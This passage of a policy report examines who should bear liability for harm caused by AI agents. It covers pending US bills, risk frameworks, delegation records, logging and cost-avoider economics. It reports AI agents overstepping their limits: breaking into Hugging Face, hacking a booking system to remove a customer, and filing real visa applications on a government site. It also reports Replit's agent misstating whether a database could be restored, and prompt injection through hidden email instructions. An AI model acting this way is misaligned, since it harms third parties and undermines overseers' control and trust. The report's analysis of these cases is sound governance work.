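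The comparison with a tool works well when an agent does what its user asked. If a salesperson tells the assistant to merge two records, the wholesaler can hardly blame the assistant for merging them. The comparison works less well when the agent does something else. In the oven email case, a stranger told the tool what to do, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face. When an ordinary tool does something its user never asked for, people usually suspect a defect that the manufacturer is responsible for.

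The FTC is testing how far its powers reach. Zweifel-Keegan reports that it has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task and with what permissions. If he is right, the FTC would in effect require one of the system designer's controls without writing a rule. Only the agency can bring a case under that law, so the café owner could not do so herself.

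Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the gaps are more serious. He warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Suppose a company tests an agent with every reasonable safeguard, and the agent still escapes and damages a stranger's computers. Hacking law doesn't apply because nobody intended the access. Negligence doesn't apply because the company was careful. Product liability probably doesn't apply either, because the company never sold the agent. The Hugging Face case may be somewhat different, because OpenAI missed warnings, which makes a negligence claim plausible. But as companies take better precautions, a larger share of the remaining accidents will be like this example, with no one liable for the damage.

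Weil's warning is also a problem for Bessent. If creators ought to be liable for whatever they build, and current law sometimes does not hold them liable, then Bessent's principle is a reason to change the law. Ohm has more confidence in existing law than Weil does, but still wants Congress to adopt strict liability (liability without proof of fault) where an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise finds that the gaps in liability are largest for the companies that develop models.

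Meanwhile, the White House has relied on informal pressure. On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", and in October a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Neither step gives an injured person a claim in court. The debate in Congress had changed little by December. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, describes Democrats calling for new security rules and Republicans complaining that the government isn't enforcing existing laws.

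### Four liability bills

Members of Congress have put forward at least four proposals that would change who pays. None had become law by early December 2026. The term "developer" in these bills can cover more than the model provider.

| Proposal | Who is liable | Standard of fault | Who may sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Defective design, inadequate warning, broken promise or unreasonably dangerous product | Federal and state attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
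| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley–Murphy) | Developers and operators | Recklessness, with criminal penalties for hacking | Prosecutors and civil claimants | Introduced in the Senate, autumn 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Strict liability | People harmed by an agent | House discussion draft, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Liability for a model's unintended actions | Third parties harmed | Discussion draft |

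#### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, sponsor the most detailed of the four bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* summarises it section by section. The bill would create a federal version of product liability for AI systems, which would end the argument over whether software is a product.

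The bill defines a developer very broadly, as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, which can be an application or a tool as well as a model. The software firm would therefore be a developer of the sales assistant, just as the model provider is a developer of the model. Both could face claims, and the bill contains no presumption that the fault lies in the model.

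An injured person could prove a defect by showing that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill leaves undefined, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A court could also infer a defect from the incident itself, if such incidents usually result from defects and other causes do not fully explain this one. This would help the wholesaler's customers a lot, because they could not easily prove which component failed, but an assistant that sends one customer's orders to another is not working as it should. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, breaking a safety law would also count as a defect.

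Deployers get considerable protection. The wholesaler would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the assistant or intentionally misused it. If it did neither, and the software firm is solvent and before the court, the judge must dismiss the wholesaler from the case. By contrast, the Cloud Security Alliance's proposal would make an Agent Owner accountable for everything the agent does.

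The protection would disappear if the developer were bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts. The wholesaler would then have to pay what the software firm would have owed and try to recover the money from it. Deployers would therefore have a new reason to check whether a supplier can pay its debts before buying an agent from it. To reduce this problem with foreign developers, the bill would require them to appoint someone in the United States who can be served with a lawsuit on their behalf.

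The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability between a developer and a deployer. The wholesaler could ask a court to strike down the software firm's $6,000 liability cap, but it would have to show that the cap was unreasonable. The software firm might also challenge its own contract with the model provider, if a court accepted that the firm was a deployer of the provider's model.

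Businesses may be unable to sue under the bill themselves. It provides for liability for harm to a "business or consumer", but it lists only attorneys general and individuals as able to sue. If Harbour Café is a company, it might have to persuade an attorney general to act for it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee emphasises in another summary that the bill does not prescribe how companies must develop their systems. The bill's endorsers include the American Association for Justice, which represents lawyers who would bring these claims. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, and would let states pass stronger protections. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* explains that a separate draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would also make developers and deployers liable, but would override state AI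 rules.

#### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley's second bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, responds to the 2026 break-ins. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and people who use an agent to commit crimes. On 1 October, Roll Call described the bill as planned, but later that day Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it.

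This bill applies to deployers more directly than the other three proposals do. A wholesaler that gave an agent administrator access to a supplier's ordering system and ignored warnings that the agent was testing passwords could be liable alongside the agent's maker. But the bill is about hacking, so it would not help a café whose records the assistant merged by mistake.

Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, which is harder to prove than negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Stanciuc describes the test for developers differently, as a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which sounds closer to negligence. OpenAI could respond to a claim of recklessness by saying that its staff did not understand the warnings they saw before the Hugging Face break-in, but that misunderstanding could itself be the fault under a negligence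 test.

#### The CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would also make it easier for third parties to sue. Strict liability would close most of the gap that Weil describes, because a careful company would still have to pay when its agent escaped.

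The effect on an ordinary office agent depends on who counts as the developer. If the term includes the software firm, an injured customer could recover damages from that firm for leaving out the permission check. If it covers only the model provider, the provider would pay for a mistake in code it had never seen. The provider could respond by raising its prices, refusing customers who give agents wide access, or demanding repayment from the software firm. Large customers could probably cope with any of these, but a small firm might lose access to the model.

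The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is a wider proposal for regulating frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description closely. The café owner is also a third party, and a model that obeys an instruction hidden in an email is doing something its developer did not intend. The provision could therefore cover prompt injection, which would be a large new liability for model providers.

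#### Against the direction of industry guidance

All four proposals place new liability on developers, and two also place it on deployers or operators. Most industry guidance, by contrast, assigns responsibility mainly to the companies that build and run the agent.

The difference arises partly because industry guidance assigns the work of preventing harm, while the bills would determine who pays when prevention fails. A law can sensibly make one company pay and leave another to install the security controls, provided the first can influence the second. For example, a model provider facing strict liability could require its customers to limit each agent's access, and charge more to those that refuse. A software firm using the model would then get its security rules from its contract with the provider instead of from a regulator.

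The bills' focus on developers partly reflects the politics of 2026. The incidents that alarmed Congress involved OpenAI and Anthropic testing their own models, so holding the developer liable was the obvious response. The senators were not considering products like a restaurant wholesaler's agent with a faulty permission check. Of the four proposals, only the AI LEAD Act, which predates those incidents, clearly makes the designer of such a product liable as a developer.

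Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Durbin is retiring from the Senate at the same time, so the AI LEAD Act will also need a new lead sponsor.

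## Which governance tools act on the agent and not the model?

The liability bills would decide who pays after an agent does harm. Other governance tools are meant to prevent the harm or catch it early, by making someone list what an agent can do, give it an identity, record its actions, submit it for vetting or report its failures. Most of them cover what the agent can access, which a test of the model alone does not. But some proposals from Congress and the White House in response to rogue agents place nearly all their duties on the company that trained the model.

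*AI Security Priorities* ranks measures by importance and cost-effectiveness, based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. They ranked sharing information about incidents second in importance and permission frameworks for agents third. A risk management framework for agents came tenth in importance but fourth in cost-effectiveness. The measure ranked most important, a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, is not specific to agents. The group is small, and one of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for agents. The paper discloses that its recommendations on permissions and risk management could expand that company's market.

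### Assessing risk by what an agent can do

A company with 30 agents cannot commission a separate security study for each. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) offers a cheaper method, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework. Two of its three authors work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework starts from an agent's capabilities, which are the actions it can carry out by itself, and not from its tools. Lists of tools go out of date quickly, and the number of tools doesn't show how many different actions an agent can take. Many search tools do the same job, while a single connector to a code-hosting site allows a dozen different actions.

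For the original sales assistant, the method would go roughly as follows:

1. The software firm lists the assistant's components (model, instructions, tools and memory), its design (how any agents connect, who can access what, and what the system monitors) and its capabilities. The version that sends its own replies has a capability called "official communication", because it writes to outsiders in the wholesaler's name without a person checking. The version that only drafts replies lacks it.
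2. The firm finds the matching entries in a risk register. Each entry combines one element from the first step with a way of failing and a resulting hazard. An agent can fail by itself, an outsider can manipulate it, or a tool can malfunction. For the email about the oven, the entry would be that an outsider manipulates the assistant's handling of data and causes a leak.
3. The firm scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. A risk that reaches the company's threshold on both scores needs controls.
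4. The firm applies the controls listed for that risk. "Cardinal" controls are compulsory within the framework, the firm should adopt or adapt "standard" ones, and "best practice" controls are for high-risk systems.
5. The firm judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It declares the capabilities, risks and controls on a form, which a central governance team can check and audit.

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two hypothetical agents. One searches the web and writes research reports. Of the 38 risks that apply to it, 10 pass the thresholds, and these lead to 17 controls. The other builds web applications for people who cannot program. Of the 48 risks that apply to it, 25 pass, partly because it can do more and partly because its company set a lower threshold for likelihood.

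The two versions of the sales assistant would get different results, whereas a test of their shared model could not distinguish them. But the scores are judgements. Khoo and colleagues score the likelihood that the coding agent deletes a database at 4 out of 5, citing the Replit case, although they also call such failures relatively rare. They score the impact at 3, exactly the threshold, because the application never leaves a test environment. A team that scored the impact at 2 for the same reason could drop the risk from its list.

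The register also covers capabilities mostly one at a time, so it can miss the dangerous combinations that Meta's Rule of Two is meant to catch. Khoo and colleagues count interactions between capabilities among the risks that often remain after a company applies the controls. A team using the framework would do well to apply Meta's rule too.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA launched in January 2026, is aimed more at managers. Under its four parts, an organisation should (1) choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's access before using it, (2) make named people accountable and decide which steps need their approval, (3) apply technical controls from development through to monitoring, and (4) give users the information and training they need. The ARC Framework is closer to a worksheet for the first and third parts. IMDA's framework is also voluntary, and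 each organisation checks its own compliance, but it has been tried on working systems. IMDA publishes company case studies, including one on PwC Singapore's report-drafting agent.

### Standards and the OWASP list

NIST published a general framework for managing AI risks in 2023, but Khoo and colleagues point out that it does not examine specific technical measures. In January 2026, NIST requested advice on securing agents, and Anthropic and others made submissions. NIST's cybersecurity centre also began a project that year on how software and AI agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) takes the project as a sign that authoritative American standards for agent identity are coming.

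The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* proposes one set of standards for frontier model companies and another for institutions that use agents. This is better than a single standard for everyone, but it has no obvious place for a software firm that sells an assistant without training a frontier model or using the assistant itself.

In September 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would give NIST a year to publish standards for deploying agents securely. Sabin (2026) reports in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* that the standards would cover evaluating agents, continuously verifying their actions and keeping tamper-proof logs. Organisations would also keep an up-to-date, machine-readable inventory of their agents. The inventory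 matters because the wholesaler cannot restrict an agent that somebody in marketing connected to the sales mailbox without telling anyone.

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA would help apply them in civilian agencies, and the bill would put pressure on companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. The standards would affect the wholesaler only if it sold ovens to the government or its customers and insurers began to ask for compliance. The bill's supporters include the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which could expect new business from it.

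OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, released a list for agentic applications in December 2025. Its ten entries are:

- hijacking of an agent's goal
- misuse of tools
- abuse of identity and privileges
- weaknesses in the supply chain
- unexpected execution of code
- poisoning of memory and context
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
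- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

A better model would help with several of these, especially the first and last, but most depend on how the designer built the system. The list is voluntary, and OWASP does not check products against it. A buyer can still use it by asking the software firm what it has done about each entry. Khoo and colleagues consider the attack-modelling method in OWASP's earlier, longer guide to agent threats highly complex, and they doubt that developers without security training could do much with the guide. The list of ten is easier to use, but developers must still work out which attacks apply to their product.

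### Agent identity and delegation

If the sales assistant logs in with a salesperson's password and changes an address, the customer database records the change under the salesperson's name. Nobody can tell later which of them made it. Giving each agent a separate identifier solves this. It also lets the wholesaler cancel the assistant's access without locking out the salesperson.

Companies already have many such accounts to manage. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1 in large organisations, although that count includes every automated script and access key as well as AI agents. In their most expensive example, they blame an "ungoverned automated agent" for the billions of dollars lost in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, but a faulty software update caused it, and no language model was involved.

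An identifier shows which agent acted but not on whose behalf. For that, the system needs a record of delegation, which grows into a chain when one agent passes work to another:

```
salesperson      → sales assistant : answer order queries, Harbour Café only, until 17:00
sales assistant  → reading agent   : read message 4127, no tools, until 16:05
```

A sensible rule is that nobody can pass on more authority than they have. If *A* delegates to *B*, then:

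permissions(*B*) ⊆ permissions(*A*)

The reading agent therefore cannot acquire the right to send emails just because the sales assistant asks. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a scheme called ARIA that stores each delegation as a separate, digitally signed record. Anyone can check which key signed the record and whether it has changed since. They consider such safeguards rare in practice. Agents seldom verify each other cryptographically, and companies seldom state who is accountable when one agent hands work to another.

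The designer has to build these records into the system, and the deployer has to keep the list of agents and permissions current. A model provider can do little to help with either task. An outside company can also check a signature without relying on the agent's claim about who sent it, which matters once the wholesaler's assistant starts dealing with a supplier's agent.

### What a log can prove

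A complete and protected log can prove that a particular credential requested a particular customer's record at 14:03, that the harness allowed the request, and that a reply containing the record was sent to a particular address. It can also show what text the model had in its context. Software can make a log hard to alter unnoticed by storing with each entry a short digital fingerprint of the previous one. If someone changes or deletes an entry in the middle, the fingerprints no longer match. But the fingerprints cannot show that an entry was accurate to begin with, or reveal an action that the harness never recorded.

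Other limits are harder to engineer away:

- A recorded approval proves that someone clicked a button, but not that they read the request.
- A valid signature proves that someone used the right key, but a thief may have stolen it.
- The presence of a hidden instruction in the context is strong evidence of an attack, but it does not prove that the model would have behaved properly without it.
- A model's own explanation of its action is more text from the model. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the database could be restored, and there is no reason to trust such a statement more because a log preserved it.

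A log is weakest on the question that matters most for dividing responsibility, which is what would have happened if one of the companies had acted differently. Hu and colleagues propose to answer it with what they call *explicit provenance*, a record designed in advance to support causal analysis. They define the contribution of a party *p* to a harm ω, given the sequence of events τ, as:

κ(*p*, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

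The second term is the probability of the harm after removing or neutralising that party's relevant decisions. Suppose investigators replay the email about the oven 100 times, and the assistant leaks the order history in 40 of the replays. It never leaks the history with the record limit that the software firm left out, and it leaks it twice with the most resistant model available but no limit. The software firm's contribution is 0.40 − 0 = 0.40, and the model provider's is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38.

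These contributions add up to 0.78, nearly twice the probability of the leak, because either precaution alone would almost have been enough. Hu and colleagues therefore convert them into shares of responsibility, counting only parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They assign any remainder to institutions that could have closed the gap, such as standards bodies. If both companies could have foreseen the leak and there is no remainder, the software firm bears 51% of the responsibility and the provider 49%.

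That even split seems wrong, because the record limit is ordinary code, while no provider knows how to train the weakness away completely. κ omits the burden of taking a precaution, which is central to the negligence formula from *Carroll Towing*. People could account for that burden only when setting the scheme's weights for legal, moral and professional considerations. They would still have to choose those weights themselves, though the arithmetic would usefully make their choice visible.

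Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can observe κ directly, and suggest estimating it from records, replays and controlled changes. So far they have tested only whether monitors can predict from the first part of a run that an agent will fail. On four benchmarks, the monitors did much better than chance, and better than a language model without special training. In web tasks, for example, a monitor estimated the risk of failure at about 52% when an agent kept clicking without typing anything.

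The monitor could help a company stop a run before it does damage, but it predicts failure without identifying the cause. For example, the agent may click repeatedly because the website is confusing. Hu and colleagues assign one warning sign to the developer of an add-on skill and another to the operator of the platform, but this is their own judgement about who was at fault, which the monitor's warnings don't establish.

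### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The clearest example of a bill that would regulate the agent is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced on 21 July 2026. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It covers agents that act for consumers on large online platforms, for example by shopping or changing account settings. Platforms would have to give these agents access on the same terms as their users, and in return the agents' providers would have to register with the FTC.

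The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) requires an agent to protect the user's data, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and not benefit itself at the user's expense. The agent must also keep real-time records and show them to the user on request. It may hand its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the other agent then owes the same duties. No contract or terms of service can waive any of these requirements. An independent body could certify an agent, which would create a presumption that the agent complies, but that body could not earn most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform.

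These duties fall on whoever operates or offers the agent, usually the system designer or the deployer. A company that only trains the underlying model would have no duties under the draft. Stanford HAI, a university institute, would go further and impose a duty of loyalty to users on both the company that trained the model and the company that offers the agent.

The draft has some weak points:

- Providers could register by vouching for themselves, and the FTC or a certifier would have up to 180 days to evaluate them. A summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) justifies registration as protection against malicious apps like the one behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Such an app could apparently operate for months before anyone assessed it.
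- The duties formally apply to the agent, which is software. The provider must take reasonable measures to ensure compliance, but the draft attributes the agent's violations to it only where there is "a pattern or practice". A single disastrous purchase might not count.
- Platforms "may" turn away unregistered agents, but the draft does not say that they must. CyberScoop reports that the FTC could strike violators off its list but could not bar platforms from using them.

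Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not cover an agent that takes over the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user. A dishonest provider could build that kind of agent to avoid the registered entrance. The bill also leaves open who bears the loss when an agent misreads a request or follows a hidden instruction. If someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive one than she had in mind, she can use the record to see what happened, but it won't establish who owes her a refund.

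The law would not cover the sales assistant, because the assistant works for the wholesaler and not for a consumer on a large platform. The café owner might benefit if she used her own shopping agent, but only on platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers.

### Incident reports and kill switches

Two days after Warner introduced his bill, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* reports that the bill would require AI developers to be able to shut a model down immediately, to report incidents and to preserve the evidence for investigators. Federal officials could order a developer to slow or stop a system they judged capable of catastrophic harm.

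The bill's sponsors talk about AI that takes actions, such as moving money or running transport systems, but the bill regulates the model developer. A practical reason for this is that a provider that serves its model from its own computers can stop every agent that depends on it, even if the agents' operators are asleep or unreachable. If a fault in one model caused thousands of agents to attack other systems, nobody else could stop them as fast.

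A switch of that kind is much too broad for the sales assistant. Shutting down the model to stop one wholesaler's leak would disable every other product built on it, yet leave the assistant's credentials valid. The switch would not work at all on a downloaded model, such as the one Hugging Face used to investigate its own break-in. For most agents, the useful switch is in the harness and the access system, where the designer and deployer control it.

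The Hugging Face case also provides doubtful support for the switch itself. OpenAI could have stopped its test at any time, but its staff did not understand the warnings they had. The duties to report incidents and keep evidence might have helped more, because another company's investigators or a government office could have connected those warnings with the intrusion.

Until October 2026, the federal government had little in place to handle such reports. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Trump administration's new framework for advanced models had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by their unreleased models. The administration mandated incident reporting after Anthropic disclosed what its models had done on government websites. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) describes one case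 in which a model under test submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department did not process any of them.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by telling AI companies to report rogue behaviour in their products and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The group discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

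The instruction formally covers all AI companies, but Stan describes the reporting system as a way for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The software firm would probably not think of itself as a lab, so if its assistant sent a customer's orders to a stranger, it would have little reason to think the White House expected a report. In the EU, by contrast, the Cyber Resilience Act already requires makers of software products to send an early warning about an attack within 24 hours.

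Even a strict reporting deadline starts only when someone notices the incident. The visa application from May came to light more than four months later. Companies can report quickly only if they have logs and monitoring that show what their agents did, so a reporting rule depends on the designer and deployer even when it names only the developer.

### Paperwork or security?

| Tool | Who must act | Who checks | Where it stands |
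|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Framework | Companies that build or run agents | Their own governance teams | Voluntary, with two hypothetical examples |
| Singapore's model framework | Organisations that build or use agents | Their own managers | Voluntary, with company case studies |
| OWASP list | Mainly system designers | Customers, if they ask | Voluntary |
| Explicit provenance | Every company in the chain | Investigators and monitoring software | Research proposal, partly tested on benchmarks |
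| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST, then deployers | Federal agencies and buyers | Bill, voluntary for most |
| AI AGENT Act | Providers of consumer agents, large platforms | The FTC and certifiers | Bill in Senate committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Model developers | Federal officials | House bill |
| White House instruction | AI companies, mainly labs | No announced enforcement | Issued October 2026 |

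Good evidence that any of these tools works would be a fall in the number or cost of incidents among the companies that used it. Khoo and colleagues do not offer such figures for the ARC Framework, and they leave validation of the risks and controls in their register to later work. Hu and colleagues measured how well monitors predict failure, but not whether anyone prevented it. The three bills cannot have reduced harm, because none is law. The closest thing to a measured effect comes from the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues. Its governance measure, a written safety specification and a named safety lead, raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points, though the safety lead was itself an AI agent.

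A fair objection to checklists is that a company can complete every item and still have an unsafe agent. For prompt injection from malicious websites, the ARC Framework's suggested controls include a guardrail that detects attacks. The software firm could install one and mark the item complete, but in the AgentDyn tests a filter of this type still let through 27.2% of attacks. The two products that IBM's testers broke into came from companies with formal security reviews. Filling in forms also costs a firm with ten employees more, relative to its size, than it costs a bank.

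Hu and colleagues respond to the complaint about cost by arguing that a lack of trust slows the deployment of agents more than the expense of keeping records does. They cite research that found self-driving cars were deployed faster in cities that put safety and transparency first. Lack of trust may be the bigger obstacle for the market as a whole, but small firms still have to pay for their own logging.

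A form can contain claims that somebody else can test. "We use input guardrails" is almost useless, because it is true of good and bad systems alike. The wholesaler can check "The assistant can open only the sender's record" in a few minutes by sending an email from one customer's address and asking for another's orders. "The agent cannot write to the live database" would have been false at Replit, and one attempted write would have shown it. If the team whose agent IBM tested had been required to name the control that isolated the agent's code and then try to get past it, they might also have discovered some of their assumptions earlier, such as the belief that a cloud environment safe for ordinary applications was safe for an agent.

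This reply justifies a checklist only if it leads to a test, and the test is the expensive part. A standard that required five testable claims about each agent, with the test results attached, would probably help the wholesaler more than a register of 48 risks that the software firm had scored itself.

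## Should responsibility move to the system designer?

Some people want responsibility for agent security to move from the model provider to the system designer. They start from the fact that a buyer can test a claim such as "The assistant can open only the sender's record", and that most claims of this kind are about something the designer built.

### The case for the shift

The software firm chose the assistant's tools and can limit the damage when the model fails. Unlike the provider of a general-purpose model, it also knows that the assistant answers sales emails, so it can work out what a malicious email might ask for. An ordinary safeguard outside the model would have helped in all four incidents described earlier.

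According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), a division of accountability for agents must settle what each party may do, who can halt an agent, who can show afterwards what it did and who bears the cost. The software firm largely controls the first three through its permission checks, stop controls and logs. Bearing the cost too would give it a reason to build them well, whereas it could save money by leaving out a check if the provider had to pay.

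*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act for people on online platforms, starts from a similar principle and would hold the company offering the agent responsible for actions outside its authorised scope, missing logs and failures to respect a cancelled permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that whoever controls a layer of the system should be liable for failures in it, and that naming a company as the system's owner should not make it responsible for layers it cannot control. The software firm does not control the model's training, so this rule would move only part of the model provider's responsibility to the firm.

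### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi put this kind of argument in economic terms. He argued that accident law should minimize the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Liability should therefore fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, even if it has done nothing wrong. That party will take a precaution when it costs less than the harm, and otherwise pay for the harm.

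Suppose a model has a weakness that lets a certain kind of email extract private data. The provider can remove it for $5 million by retraining the model, or each deployer can guard against it for $2,000. With *n* deployments, the two approaches cost the same when:

2,000 × *n* = 5,000,000, so *n* = 2,500

Below 2,500 deployments, the deployers' precautions are cheaper in total. Above that, the provider's fix is.

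This comparison leaves out the system designer. Suppose the designer is a software firm that builds the protection into its product for $50,000 and sells the product to 100 wholesalers. The protection then costs $500 per deployment.

| Deployments | Every deployer guards itself | Every software firm protects its product | Provider removes the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $1 million | $250,000 | $5 million |
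| 2,500 | $5 million | $1.25 million | $5 million |
| 10,000 | $20 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| 50,000 | $100 million | $25 million | $5 million |

The software firms can prevent the harm at the lowest cost up to 10,000 deployments. A popular model probably supports many more than that, so the provider should remove any weakness it can. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* makes the same point about product design in general, where a company can make a central change once and spare every user from having to take constant care.

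The size of the harm matters too. If the weakness costs 10,000 deployments an average of $300 each, the total loss is $3 million. Spending $5 million to prevent it would be wasteful, and under Calabresi's rule the provider would pay the claims instead.

The answer changes for a risk that only one deployment has. Suppose the wholesaler's staff type credit terms into the "notes" field of each customer's record, and the assistant sometimes quotes from the notes when it answers a question about an order. The provider cannot see this, and a better model would not fix it, because quoting from the notes is usually helpful. To find such problems, the provider would have to inspect every deployment, so its costs would rise with every customer. If an inspection costs $3,000 and the wholesaler can hide the field for $200, the wholesaler is the cheaper avoider however many customers the provider has.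 The software firm could have asked about the field when it installed the assistant, but it is not the cheapest avoider either.

People who apply Calabresi's test to AI reach different answers, partly because they have different harms in mind. An article in Lawfare names the developer of the agent or system, who makes choices about training data, model design and safeguards. That description covers both the model provider and the software firm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers securities law and names the financial firm that uses the model, because that firm has compliance staff. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, although companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share.

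American courts may not apply the test in its pure form. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful. An injured person would then have to prove that the maker was careless, which Calabresi's rule does not require.

The worked example also assumes that one party can remove the whole problem, which nobody can yet do for prompt injection. A provider can make successful attacks rarer, and a designer can make each one less harmful, so a secure agent usually needs both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law to explain that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party exempt from responsibility will tend to invest too little in reducing it. Moving all the responsibility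 to the software firm would exempt the provider.

### Objections to the shift

#### Small firms lack skill and information

A software firm with ten employees may have no security specialist. IBM's testers broke into agents at companies that had formal security reviews, and even those companies had misjudged what was protecting them. Liability also puts limited pressure on a small firm. A firm that owns $200,000 can lose no more than that, even if its mistake costs customers $2 million.

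Lack of skill is a weak excuse for selling a dangerous product. A two-person company that makes ovens still has to wire them safely. A software firm without security expertise can buy a ready-made sandbox, or sell an agent that only drafts replies until it can afford to build one that sends them safely. The firm has a better excuse when it lacks information, because it cannot find out for itself how the provider trained the model or which attacks succeeded in the provider's private tests.

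#### One flaw affects every customer

A new attack on a popular model could work against thousands of agents on the same day. If every designer has to build its own defence, many agents will stay exposed for a long time. In a letter of 17 November to the director of national intelligence, senators warned that organisations can take weeks or months to test and install fixes across connected systems (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They added that the country cannot rely on individual companies to solve a problem this broad. A provider that hosts its own model can update it for all its customers at once.

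The market may not give the provider enough reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of one provider and several competing firms that buy access to its AI, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider's safety training helps all the firms, while each firm's training helps only itself. The provider may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. The firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each gains partly by taking sales from its rivals.

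In the worked example with 10,000 deployments, the provider's $5 million fix would save the deployers $20 million in precautions. If the provider could recover only $4 million of that through higher fees, it would not make the fix. Tsoy's result is theoretical and covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, but it suggests a weakness can persist even when it is obvious which party could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

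This is a good reason to keep duties with the provider, but the designer is still responsible too. Between the discovery of an attack and the provider's update, only the limits the designer has set around the model protect the customer. An assistant that can open only one record at a time exposes little data in that period, even if the model is compromised.

#### The model can cause harm without an attacker

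In Australia, a user asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, Axios reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that when a practice visa form failed to load, Anthropic's model found the real form on a government website and filed applications there. Neither case involved an attacker, and both models worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Training probably strongly influences that tendency.

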